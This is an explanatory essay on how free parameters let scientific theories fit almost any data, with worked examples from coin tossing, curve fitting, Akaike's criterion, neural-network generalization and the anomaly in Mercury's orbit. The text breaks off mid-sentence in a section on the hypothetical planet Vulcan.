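# Free parameters and prediction: why a theory can seem to predict anything when its inputs are unknown

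## What it means for a theory to have free inputs

A free input is anything a theory needs to give a definite prediction but does not itself supply. Often it is a number, called a parameter. Newton's law of gravitation gives the form of the attraction between two masses, but somebody has to measure its strength. Epidemic models need the share of infected people who die. A free input can also be a probability distribution, an object that nobody has seen, or a person's goal. Theories of choice, for example, need a description of what the chooser values.

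Almost every quantitative theory has free inputs, and they are not a problem by themselves. The problem arises when someone chooses an input's value after seeing the result. The theory then matches the result, and the match can look like a successful prediction even if another value would have matched the opposite result just as well. Philosophers, statisticians, economists and biologists have all written about this, mostly using different terms. Much of their work concerns which results a theory rules out before its inputs are set, and what evidence could set them without relying on the result being tested.

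### "Some value" and "every value"

A theory with a free input predicts X only if it yields X with every plausible value of that input. Saying that it yields X with some value is a weaker claim, because the same theory can also yield the opposite of X with another value. People easily mistake the weaker claim for the stronger one, partly because the word "explains" covers both.

In *Science*, a lecture on what separates science from pseudo-science, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save a child. The psychologist Alfred Adler held that feelings of inferiority drive behaviour, and his theory can explain both acts. On this theory, both men felt inferior, but the murderer needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the rescuer needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. The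 free input is what each man needed to prove, and the only evidence for it is the act it should explain. To predict either act, an Adlerian would have had to know the man's need before he acted.

Many cases lie between "some values yield X" and "every value yields X". If most plausible values yield X and a few do not, the theory makes X probable, and how probable depends on how much weight each value deserves. A prior is a probability distribution that assigns those weights before the test data are known. Given a prior, we can calculate the theory's predictions.

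### A coin with an unknown chance of heads

In the first of two theories about a coin, the chance of heads is exactly 0.5, so the theory has no free input. In the second, the chance of heads is fixed but unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely before any tosses, so the theory has one free parameter with a flat prior. Someone then tosses the coin 100 times.

On the unknown-chance theory, every count from 0 to 100 heads has the same probability, 1/101, or about 0.0099. This can be shown by drawing 101 numbers at random between 0 and 1. The first number is the coin's chance of heads, and each of the other 100 counts as a head if it falls below the first. The first number is equally likely to have any rank among the 101, so the number of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log Bayes factor* gives the formula for any number of tosses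 and for priors other than the flat one.

The fair-coin theory spreads its probability very differently:

| Heads in 100 tosses | Fair coin | Unknown chance, averaged over all values | Unknown chance, at its best value | Which theory the count favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0796 | 0.0099 | 0.0796 | fair coin, 8 to 1 |
| 60 | 0.0108 | 0.0099 | 0.0812 | fair coin, 1.1 to 1 |
| 61 | 0.0071 | 0.0099 | 0.0816 | unknown chance, 1.4 to 1 |
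| 70 | 0.00002 | 0.0099 | 0.0868 | unknown chance, about 430 to 1 |
| 80 | 0.0000000004 | 0.0099 | 0.0993 | unknown chance, about 23 million to 1 |

Any count from 40 to 60 therefore favours the fair coin, and any count outside that range favours the unknown chance.

Four terms help describe the table. A family of models is the set of all the definite models produced by giving a theory's free inputs their permitted values. The fit of a family is how closely its best member matches data already in hand. The unknown-chance theory always fits at least as well as the fair-coin theory, because 0.5 is one of its permitted values, and it usually fits better because some other value does. Flexibility is the range of possible data that a family can match. The unknown-chance theory can match every count of heads, since for each count there is a chance of heads that makes it the most likely. Predictive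 content is what a theory rules out, or makes improbable, before the data are in. The fair-coin theory has more of it, since it puts about 96 per cent of its probability on the 21 counts from 40 to 60, while the unknown-chance theory puts 21 per cent there.

In the row for 60 heads, the unknown-chance theory at its best value, 0.6, makes that count more than seven times as probable as the fair coin does. Yet 60 heads counts very slightly in favour of the fair coin, because nobody had named 0.6 beforehand. It was one of many possible values, most of which would have made 60 heads very unlikely. The figure of 0.0099 is the average probability of 60 heads over all the possible values, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood of the family.

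The average depends on the prior, which is the weak point of the method. Suppose a third person holds that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, with all values in that range equally likely. This theory also has one unknown parameter, but it still predicts a good deal, since it gives 50 heads a probability of about 0.047 and 80 heads a probability below one in a million. So we can't judge much about how well a theory predicts from the fact that it has a free input until someone states which values are plausible. If they choose those values after counting the heads, they can fit them to the result, just as they could have fitted the parameter itself.

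### Inputs that the data can fix, and inputs that they cannot

We can estimate the coin's chance of heads by tossing it. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, values from roughly 0.71 to 0.87 remain plausible, and 8,000 heads in 10,000 tosses would narrow the range to within about 0.01 of 0.8. For some inputs, though, no amount of the same kind of data will determine the value.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans formalized the distinction between identified and unidentified inputs in 1949. In a passage quoted by Manski (2026) in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Koopmans supposes that the investigator knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which only an infinite sample could supply. An input is identified if that knowledge would fix its value, and unidentified if two different values imply the same distribution. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson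 and colleagues, 2025), a guide for biologists who build models, likewise requires that different values lead to different distributions for the observations. The vocabulary beyond this core definition is complicated. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, found more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification in econometrics alone.

A straight line gives the simplest example of parameters that data cannot determine separately. *Persistence-infectivity trade-offs in environmentally transmitted pathogens change population-level disease dynamics* (2018) points out that in the equation y = (m₁ + m₂)x + b, the data can fix the sum of m₁ and m₂ but not their individual values, however many points one measures. If the slope is 3, m₁ and m₂ could be 1 and 2, 0 and 3, or 13 and −10. Raising m₁ and lowering m₂ by the same amount leaves every value of y unchanged. This offsetting is called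 compensation, and it also occurs in formulas where it is harder to spot. Preston and colleagues give the example θ₁exp(θ₂x + θ₃), where a larger θ₃ has the same effect as a larger θ₁.

The line still summarizes the data, and predicting y at a new x requires only the sum of m₁ and m₂. Other questions depend on their separate values. If m₁ stands for one cause and m₂ for another, the data are consistent with a slope of 1, 0 or 13 after the second cause is removed. A theory can therefore match everything observed and still give no definite answer to such a question.

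Suppose a clerk records a million tosses of a coin and gets a fixed share of them wrong, at random. The record shows 80 per cent heads. A coin with a 0.8 chance of heads and a perfect clerk would produce that record. So would a coin with a 0.9 chance and a clerk who errs one time in eight, or a coin that always lands heads and a clerk who errs one time in five. More tosses recorded by the same clerk would not show which of these is true. A different kind of evidence would help, such as watching the clerk record some tosses that one can see. Evidence about an input's value that does not come from the data under test is called an independent constraint.

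Biologists call an input structurally unidentifiable if even unlimited, noise-free data could not determine its value, and practically unidentifiable if the available data are too few or too noisy to do so. Better data can solve the practical problem. For the structural problem, *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018) warns that sampling more densely or for longer "is doomed to fail", and the investigator has to measure something else, measure the input itself, or remove a redundant parameter. Fitting software usually returns a number even when an input is unidentifiable, so it gives no automatic warning. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) lists as a common mistake the assumption that an optimisation algorithm has found the unique value of such a parameter.

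One test for both kinds fixes the doubtful input at a series of values and, at each one, readjusts all the other inputs to give the best fit they can. The input is structurally unidentifiable if the fit stays exactly as good across a range of values, and practically unidentifiable if it worsens only slightly, though how slightly is a matter of judgement. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that the practical kind still lacks an agreed mathematical definition. Preston and colleagues also show that whether an input is identifiable can depend on its value. In the formula 1 + 1/θ, moving θ from 0.1 to 0.2 takes the output from 11 to 6, which is an obvious change, but moving θ from 100 to 200 takes it only from 1.01 to 1.005, which a little noise would hide.

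Data sometimes narrow an input to a range without fixing its value, which is called set identification or partial identification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The shopper may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, but not six oranges. Similarly, if the clerk is right more often than wrong, a record of 80 per cent heads confines the coin's chance of heads to the range from 0.8 to 1.

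Manski, who has done much to develop the method, applies it to missing data. Suppose researchers trace 70 per cent of a group of patients and find that 60 per cent of those have survived, which is 42 per cent of the whole group. If all the untraced patients died, the group's survival rate is 42 per cent, and if they all lived, it is 72 per cent. The width of this range equals the share of patients missing, so a larger study with the same share missing would not narrow it. Assuming that the untraced patients survived at the same rate as the others gives a single figure, 60 per cent, but that figure is no more believable than the assumption.

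Ranges for the same input can also be combined, so a theory can exclude some results even when nobody knows the input exactly. In Manski's example, the data on three doctors' patients place the probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. If the third range had instead run from 0.65 to 1, it would not have overlapped the second, and the data would have ruled out a common probability.

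When the evidence leaves a range of hypotheses standing, Milton Friedman, whom Manski quotes, advised economists to choose one by admittedly somewhat arbitrary criteria such as simplicity. Manski objects that nobody has shown why simpler hypotheses should be likelier to be true, and would have scientists report what follows from every value in the range. This is the "every" claim again, limited to the values that fit the data, and the theory predicts whatever is true for all of them.

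### What a good fit leaves out

Psychologists have argued over the same point. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, objected to their field's habit of proposing a quantitative theory with free parameters, adjusting the parameters until the theory's curve runs close to the data, and presenting the close fit as support for the theory. They argued that a reader also needs three facts that a good fit does not provide.

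Suppose a theory of memory closely fits a curve of recall falling over time. This fit is little evidence for the theory if other parameter values would have let it fit a curve that rises, or one that dips and recovers. Even if the theory rules out rising curves, the measurements may be so scattered that a gently rising line would also fit them acceptably, in which case the data don't firmly rule out rising curves. And even if the data clearly fall, if nobody ever thought it plausible that people would remember more as time passed, then the theory would have fitted every plausible result and was never at real risk of failing.

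They therefore recommend working out how the theory constrains the possible outcomes when its parameters are left free, checking how firmly the actual outcome agrees with those constraints, and then asking whether plausible alternative outcomes would have violated them.

Roberts and Pashler also claimed that no theory supported mainly by good fits seemed to have led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three from psychology and three from outside it, including Kepler's work. The *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* called the three psychological cases flawed. It accepted the other three as good science but denied that they were counterexamples, because in each it was clear how the theory constrained outcomes and that data might have contradicted it. If cases are sorted this way, the historical claim is hard to assess, because any success in which the theory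 clearly risked failure counts as good practice and drops out of the comparison. The logical point, that a fit supports a theory strongly only if the theory might plausibly have failed the test, does not depend on the historical claim. Vanpaemel (2020) restates it in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*. Someone still has to judge which failures were plausible and, as with the coin's prior, should do so before the result is known.

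### Theories that forbid nothing

Popper had argued in his lecture that risking refutation is central to science. "The more a theory forbids, the better it is", he wrote, and he considered a theory unscientific if no conceivable event could refute it. His example of a risky prediction was Einstein's, that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced during an eclipse. Had the astronomers found no displacement, the theory would have been refuted. Popper argued that astrologers avoid this risk by making vague predictions, and that defenders of some other theories reinterpret them to fit the result after a prediction fails.

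Taken literally, the criterion is too strict for probabilistic theories. Both theories of the coin allow every count. Even a fair coin can land heads 80 times in 100 tosses, though the probability is only about four in ten billion. The criterion is more useful as a matter of degree, and Popper allowed that some theories are riskier than others. The fair-coin theory is very risky because it makes most counts very improbable, while the unknown-chance theory is hardly risky at all.

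The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a hypothesis implies an observation only together with assumptions about instruments, surroundings and other laws. When the prediction fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example, an experiment by Foucault on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that light travels faster in air, and many took this as the end of the particle theory. Duhem replied that the result condemned only the whole group of propositions from which physicists had derived the prediction, and that with enough effort they could have built a particle theory that agreed with it. The Psychonomic Society's *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*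 gives a similar example: if a study of alertness goes against a theory, many people will say that the theory may be true and the measure of alertness flawed. An auxiliary assumption that researchers can replace after seeing the result works just like a parameter they can adjust.

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence does not settle what to believe. They usually have rival theories in mind, whereas free inputs produce rival values within one theory. Butterfield, in *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014), draws a similar contrast between a general theory that admits many models and the detailed description of a single model, but concedes that the contrast is vague. Newton's mechanics, for example, predicts the same observations whether the universe is at rest or drifting at any constant velocity. One can call these infinitely many rival theories, as the philosopher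 Bas van Fraassen did, or one theory with an unidentified input. The distinction matters more when the rivals make different predictions. If they are values within one theory, ruling out one value does not refute the theory, and only a result that no permitted value can match counts against the theory as a whole.

W. V. O. Quine wrote that a person can hold any statement true "come what may", given enough changes elsewhere in their beliefs. Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) replies that such arguments confuse four relations between a theory and the evidence: the theory may be logically compatible with the evidence, entail it, explain it, or be supported by it. One can always make a theory compatible with the evidence by deleting whichever assumption led to the failed prediction, but the theory then loses everything else that the assumption helped to explain. A theory can also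 entail the evidence without being supported by it. Laudan's example is a theory built by mechanically manipulating the evidence itself, and a parameter read off from the data fits that description. Laudan allowed that there may always be some equally good rival to a theory, but argued that nobody had shown every rival to be equally good, which would make a flat earth as well supported as a round one.

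According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laudan's reply does not quite answer Quine, who held that the rules of good reasoning are themselves beliefs one could revise. But for people who accept the ordinary rules of probability, the coin example supports Laudan, because eighty heads is compatible with both theories yet favours one by millions to one.

A theory that can accommodate any single observation may still rule out some combinations of observations. In *Theories That Can Explain Everything*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Chris_Leong (2020) wrote that evolutionary psychology, the standard example, has so many degrees of freedom that no single observation is strong evidence against it, though the general idea that evolution shaped human behaviour is hard to doubt. A commenter, gjm, added that people can propose an evolutionary advantage for almost any trait, but the explanations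 for two traits may contradict each other, and then the theory implies that the traits should not occur together.

Suppose one run of 100 coin tosses gives 80 heads and a second run gives 20. The unknown-chance theory fits each run well separately, with a chance of heads of 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second. But under the theory, the coin has one fixed chance, and the value that best fits both runs together, 0.5, gives the pair a probability of about 2 in 10 billion billion. A defender could let the chance differ from run to run, but that adds a free input for every run. With no limit on how the chances vary, the theory is again compatible with any series of counts.

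## Curve fitting: how one adjustable number can match any data

Physicists have a saying that a theory with a few free parameters can match anything. In the spring of 1953, Freeman Dyson went to Chicago to show Enrico Fermi his students' calculations of how mesons, particles involved in the strong nuclear force, scatter off protons. The results agreed fairly well with Fermi's measurements. But the sums in the students' theory did not converge, so they had cut them off at arbitrary points. Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters they had used, and Dyson said four. As Dyson (2004) recalled in *Nature*, Fermi replied that his friend John von Neumann used to say, "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and that a fifth would let him make it wiggle its trunk.

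Dyson's group published the calculation and moved on to other work. Dyson later judged that Fermi had been right, because no theory of the strong force could have been adequate before physicists knew that mesons and protons contain quarks. He also stressed that Fermi's intuition had decided the matter, since theory and experiment agreed. The discovery of quarks shows that the meson theory was wrong, but not that its four cut-offs could have matched very different measurements. Someone would have had to vary the cut-offs to find that out.

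### Drawing the elephant

Others took von Neumann's remark about fitting an elephant literally. They treated an outline as the path of a moving point and wrote its horizontal and vertical positions as sums of waves. A few slow waves give a rough oval, and faster ones add the bumps. In 1975 James Wei needed about 30 terms to draw an elephant this way. Mayer, Khairy and Howard (2010), in *Drawing an elephant with four complex parameters*, started from a picture of an elephant, discarded every wave less than a tenth as strong as the strongest, and were left with four complex numbers. Each complex number is a pair of ordinary numbers, so the drawing takes eight ordinary numbers.

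*Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters* (2024) presents an elephant seen from the front, drawn with a constant and four cosine waves with frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 8. The paper acknowledges that one could also count eight parameters, presumably because the waves with frequencies 2, 4, 5 and 6 have coefficients of zero. A count of four leaves out the choice of frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 8, which somebody had to make to suit an elephant. The paper also notes that the puzzle becomes trivial without agreed rules, because one could define an "elephant" curve that needs no parameters.

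So the number of parameters depends on how one writes the formula. It is an even worse guide to flexibility than the elephant examples suggest, because one parameter can fit any set of points.

### Storing the data in the digits of one number

Suppose an experimenter measures a quantity y at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 and gets 0.27, 0.81, 0.45 and 0.63. Joining the digits after the decimal points gives the single number θ = 0.27814563. The theory is that y equals 100ˣ times θ, with the digits to the left of the decimal point dropped.

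| x | Measured value | 100ˣ × θ | Predicted y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27814563 | 0.27814563 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 27.814563 | 0.814563 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 2,781.4563 | 0.4563 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 278,145.63 | 0.63 |

Every prediction is within 0.01 of the measurement. Each step in x moves the decimal point in θ two places to the right, which brings the next measurement to the front. Storing five digits per measurement would bring the errors below 0.00001. A fifth measurement of 0.09 would change θ to 0.2781456309, and one of 0.99 would change it to 0.2781456399. The formula has one parameter, but no measurements between 0 and 1 could refute it.

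The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi published a smooth function that does this in 2018, and Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, built one up step by step and applied it to drawings, sounds and pictures. Boué's formula is

y = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

where α is the parameter and τ is the number of binary digits stored for each data point. It works like the table. Multiplying by 2^(xτ) moves the binary point τ places to the right for each step in x. The squared sine wave replaces the rule about throwing away whole numbers, because a wave repeats itself and adding a whole number of cycles makes no difference. The arcsin √α recovers the stored string of digits from α. To compensate for the wave, Boué passes each measurement through its inverse before storing it, so that the original value comes out at the end.

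With 8 binary digits per point, the curve misses each point by no more than about 2.5 per cent of the full range. Boué found values of α for which the curve draws animals, reproduces a recording of a voice saying "Hello world", and generates small colour pictures of ships and frogs, each made up of 3,072 numbers.

To match more points, α needs more digits. Fifty points at 8 binary digits each need 400 binary digits, or about 120 decimal digits, and a thousand points need about 2,400 decimal digits. The parameter is as long as the data because it is the data in another notation. A straight line summarizing a thousand points would need only two numbers of perhaps three or four digits each, but most sets of a thousand points would lie nowhere near any line.

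Boué also tested whether the function could forecast, using an α of about 230 digits that encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index. The curve reproduced all 95. Beyond them it jumped randomly within the range of the earlier prices, because those later values came from meaningless digits past the ones that stored the data.

If every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, each possible set of four two-digit measurements has a probability of one in 100 million, the same as if the measurements were drawn at random. The marginal likelihood of the one-parameter family is therefore no higher than that of pure chance, however good the fit.

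Marginal Revolution's blog post *A One Parameter Equation That Can Exactly Fit Any Scatter Plot* (2018) concluded from Piantadosi's result that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, is wrong, because a model with a single parameter can overfit. The result does refute the razor if simplicity is measured by the number of parameters, but not if it is measured by the number of digits needed to state them. Boué recommends measures of the second kind, which are based on how far a model compresses the data. Piantadosi instead concluded that science needs constraints on theories "enforced independently from the measured data set", a view the post quotes with approval.

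### A sine curve of free frequency

The curve sin(αx) has one adjustable number, α, which sets how fast it oscillates. The curve can be used to label points by marking them plus where it is above zero and minus elsewhere. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) describes a construction by Levin and Denker that chooses α to match any labels on points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on.

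Suppose the labels at the first three points are minus, plus, minus. The calculation starts with 1, adds 10 because the first label is minus, adds nothing for the second, and adds 1,000 because the third is minus. The total is 1,011, and α is 1,011π. At 0.1 the curve's angle is 101.1π, which is 50 full turns and another 1.1π, where the sine is negative. At 0.01 it is 10.11π, or five turns and 0.11π, where the sine is positive. At 0.001 it is 1.011π, where the sine is negative again. The digits of 1,011, read from right to left after the first, are 1, 0, 1, which are the three labels with 1 standing for minus and 0 for plus.

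Statisticians measure this kind of flexibility by a family's VC dimension, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. The VC dimension is three for straight lines dividing points on a page and infinite for the sine curve.

But the points at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 were chosen to make the trick work. Burges shows that no frequency gives the labels plus, plus, minus, plus at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. Let the angle at x = 1 be δ, ignoring full turns. A plus at x = 1 puts δ between 0° and 180°. A plus at x = 2, where the angle is 2δ, narrows δ to less than 90°. A minus at x = 3 requires δ to be at least 60°. The angle at x = 4 is then between 240° and 360°, where the sine is negative. After plus, plus, minus, every permitted frequency gives a minus, so the theory makes a definite prediction even though nobody knows its parameter. How much a family of curves can match therefore depends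 on where the data lie, and a critic who says that a theory "can fit anything" should specify which possible observations they mean.

### Overfitting and held-out data

Measurements contain errors, and a flexible family of curves can fit the errors along with the pattern. Suppose the true law is y = x, and measurements at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1.2, 1.8, 3.2 and 3.8, each off by 0.2. A cubic, which has four parameters, passes exactly through all four points. The best straight line, which has two, misses by up to 0.24. At x = 5 the cubic predicts 2.0 and the line predicts 4.8. If the fifth measurement is 5.2, the cubic is off by 3.2 and the line by 0.4.

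Overfitting means adjusting a model to chance features of the existing data, which makes it less accurate on new data. Burges gives an extreme case, the "notebook classifier", which writes down the correct label of each example until its notebook is full, then gives every later example one fixed label. It makes no errors on the recorded examples, but if there are two equally common labels, it mislabels about half of the new ones.

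The usual safeguard is to set the parameters using part of the data and test the predictions on the rest. When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation, in which each part of the data is held out in turn. With the five measurements above, one can leave out each in turn, fit both curves to the other four and predict the missing one. The line misses by 0.34 on average and the cubic by 1.7, even though the cubic fits more closely than the line when both are fitted to all five points.

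### Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate accuracy on new data without holding any back. For each family one calculates

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters and L is the probability that the family's best member gives to the data. The family with the lowest score is expected to predict best. The penalty of 2 per parameter has a simple explanation when errors follow the bell curve and their typical size is known. Fitting one more parameter brings the curve closer to the sample by an average of one unit, even if the parameter corresponds to nothing real, where a unit is the typical squared error. By following the sample's accidents it also takes the curve one unit further from fresh measurements at the same points. The fit in hand thus flatters the model by two units per parameter, and the penalty takes them back.

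In the example with five measurements and a typical error of 0.2, the line scores 4.8 for its misses plus 4 for its parameters, or 8.8. The cubic scores 3.7 plus 8, or 11.7. Both scores leave out the same constant. The line is the better choice, as it was in cross-validation, because its score is lower.

The estimate is reliable only if new data come from the same process as the old and cover a similar range, so a good score is little evidence that a formula will extrapolate far beyond the data. Outside simple cases like this one, the sample must also be large compared with the number of parameters. The best value of a parameter must also shift only slightly when the data shift slightly. The one-parameter function fails this last condition, since a small change to one measurement changes some of the digits of α, and a tiny change to α can produce a very different curve. Akaike's formula would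 still give the function an excellent score, with a penalty of only 2 for its single parameter. Someone who invents hundreds of formulas and reports the one with the best score has also overfitted, through the choice of formula.

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober introduced Akaike's work to philosophy in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They argued that data can support a conclusion about the form of a curve if the aim is to predict accurately. Philosophers had usually held that data cannot do this, because endless curves pass through any set of points, and that the choice must rest on simplicity, background theory or prior probabilities. *Simplicity in Model Selection*, a later philosophical treatment, calls it "quite a revelation" that simplicity, which had seemed to need deep human insight, appeared within a mechanical rule.

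A straight line is a cubic whose extra coefficients are zero, so the claim that some line is true can never be more probable than the claim that some cubic is. Lines can still be expected to predict better, so the argument gives a reason to use them without assuming that nature is simple. But this conclusion depends on assumptions in the formula that the data do not establish, including that the future resembles the past and that the number of parameters is a fair measure of flexibility.

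### What held-out data leave open

Passing a test on held-out data is good evidence that a tuned model will keep working in similar circumstances, but not that the theory behind it ruled out much before tuning. For the coin with an unknown chance of heads, 80 heads in the first 100 tosses lead to a forecast of about 80 in the next 100, and 20 heads would have led to an equally good forecast of about 20. The second run tests only whether the chance stays constant. Economists have a measure of how much a theory rules out before tuning, called restrictiveness, which comes up in connection with choices under risk.

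Held-out data also don't expose errors that they share with the rest of the data, as happens when the clerk misrecords a fixed fraction of all the tosses.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between predicting evidence and accommodating it. According to *State of the field*, a review of their debate, most now ask whether scientists used the evidence to construct the theory. Evidence they did not use can count as predicted even if it was already known. Held-out data meet this standard for the parameter's value, since they were not used to set it. They may not meet it for the theory's formula, if the inventor looked at all the data before choosing one.

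### Neural networks that can fit random labels

Modern neural networks are the strongest counterexample to the idea that a flexible model cannot predict. They have millions or billions of parameters, often more than there are data points, yet they can predict well. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced the correct labels on the training pictures for image-recognition networks with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". The networks learned the random labels, which they could only do by memorizing them. But networks of the same kind, trained on the correct labels, did well on new pictures. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the usual theories of generalization (accuracy on new data) could not explain this, and they still held that view in 2021.

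Wilson (2025) recounts the experiment in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* and argues that statisticians already had the tools to explain it. Burges, for example, had pointed out in 1998 that a method that gives each new example the label of its nearest known neighbour can match any labels and still work well on new examples. Wilson's own example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰, fitted with a penalty on the size of each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the points lie on a straight line, the procedure finds that line, because it is the exact fit with the smallest penalty. If the points are pure noise, the procedure uses the high powers to fit the noise. It can use any curve in the family, but it uses the complicated ones only when simpler ones don't fit the data. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a hard restriction on which curves one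 may use. In a test on three problems with varying amounts of data, a 15th-order polynomial with the graded penalty did as well as or better than both a plain 15th-order polynomial and a quadratic.

An old theorem puts numbers on the idea. Before seeing the data, give every possible rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to no more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

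error on new data ≤ error on training data + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. The size of the family does not appear. What counts is the weight of the rule that training arrives at, and one can give more weight to rules that take fewer binary digits to write down, halving it for each extra digit.

Suppose there are 50,000 training pictures of ten kinds of object, and δ is 0.05. A rule that takes 1,000 binary digits to write down will do at most about 8 percentage points worse on new pictures than on the training pictures. A rule that reproduces 50,000 random labels needs about 166,000 digits, since it has to contain the list of labels. The last term of the formula is then more than 100 percentage points, so the formula guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing for Boué's function, whose parameter grows by 8 binary digits with every data point.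 For a real network with millions of parameters, Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues guaranteed, with 95 per cent confidence, an error of at most 16.6 per cent on a standard set of such pictures. They could do this because the trained network could be compressed far below its nominal size.

Wilson also reports that larger networks often compress better after training than smaller ones. This helps explain double descent, a pattern in which error on new data falls as parameters are added, rises, and then falls again. Near the peak, the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, so there are very few exact fits, and these must bend sharply to match every error in the data. With many more parameters, there are countless exact fits, and in simple linear models the standard method picks the one with the smallest coefficients.

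It is less clear why training a large network should tend towards compressible solutions. One common explanation is the training algorithm, which adjusts the parameters using small random batches of data. Wilson doubts that this is essential, because Chiang and colleagues got competitive results by drawing parameters at random until a set fitted the training data. Wilson prefers the explanation that solutions that predict well take up much more of the space of possible parameters than those that don't, and that this difference grows with the size of the network. But Wilson calls the cause an open question.

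Flexible models can therefore predict. But a network's good fit to its training data is no evidence that it will, since it could have fitted random labels just as well, so the evidence has to come from new data. A flexible theory can be defended in the same way as a network only if something favours some versions of the theory over others before the result is known. In a network, the design and the training procedure do this, although engineers often choose both based on what worked on earlier data. Someone who defends a flexible scientific theory has to say which versions they favour.

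## Mercury's orbit: a hidden planet, an adjustable law and a theory with nothing to adjust

Nineteenth-century astronomers had to choose between adjustable explanations of this kind for the orbit of Mercury. The planet travels round the Sun in an ellipse that itself slowly turns, so the perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward a little on every circuit. Seen from the Earth, it moves 5,599 arcseconds a century, or about a degree and a half. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, attribute about 5,025 arcseconds to the slow change in direction of the Earth's axis, which shifts the reference point for the measurements, and 531 to the pull of the other planets. That leaves about 43 arcseconds a century, the angle that a two-centimetre coin covers at a distance of 100 metres.

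The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced the excess in 1859. Newton's law of gravitation and the known planets could not account for it, so either there was something near the Sun that nobody had seen, or the law was wrong.

### Neptune

Le Verrier had good reason to suspect an unseen body. Uranus had also strayed from its calculated path, and he and the English astronomer John Couch Adams had each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to cause this. In 1846 Johann Galle looked where Le Verrier suggested and found Neptune the same night, within a degree of the predicted position.

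The new planet's mass and orbit were free inputs, and Le Verrier got both wrong. He started from a numerical rule about the spacing of planets, which put Neptune much too far out, and his calculation compensated for the extra distance with about twice the true mass. The direction he predicted was still nearly right because the two errors largely offset each other over the decades when Neptune was disturbing Uranus most.

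Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in asking how strongly the motion of Uranus supported a hidden planet before anyone saw it. The alternative is that the deviations were only errors of measurement. The planet would produce deviations with a known pattern but an unknown strength, and the odds the data give in its favour are

(1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp[½ z² λ/(1 + λ)]

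z measures how closely the deviations follow the pattern, and λ grows with the range of strengths that seemed possible beforehand. If λ is 9,999, the left-hand factor is 1/100, which is the penalty for not knowing the strength. If z is 6, the exponential is about 65 million, so the evidence favors the planet by about 650,000 to one. A good match to a long series of deviations easily outweighs the penalty for one free input.

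Costa concludes that Neptune's existence was virtually certain before Galle saw it. But the calculation includes only two explanations, a planet and measurement error, and an altered law of gravity could also leave a regular pattern in Uranus's orbit. Galle's observation was stronger evidence because it did not come from that orbit.

Astronomers had much less to match in Mercury's orbit than in Uranus's. Uranus's departure from its predicted path had changed over the years, while Mercury's perihelion moved too fast by one steady amount, so any explanation with a single adjustable number could reproduce it.

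### Four ways to save Newton's theory

Le Verrier proposed a planet between Mercury and the Sun, which astronomers named Vulcan. Its mass and its distance from the Sun were both free parameters. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) explains that the 43 arcseconds impose only one condition on the two. The effect on Mercury grows roughly with the mass times the square of the distance from the Sun, so a Vulcan half as far out would need four times the mass. Infinitely many possible planets would therefore each give exactly 43 arcseconds.

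Some of those planets should have been visible. A French amateur named Lescarbault reported a body crossing the Sun in 1859, and James Watson and Lewis Swift reported others in 1878. In *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894), the American astronomer Asaph Hall noted that none of these discoveries had satisfied astronomers, and that such bodies would also disturb the other planets. According to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), eclipse expeditions in 1901, 1905 and 1908 were still partly searches for Vulcan, and found nothing credible. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that a body of 1/17 of Mercury's mass, roughly what Le Verrier inferred from Lescarbault's sighting, could not cause the anomaly in Mercury's orbit on any realistic orbit of its own. The body would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people might have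 noticed such a planet in antiquity.

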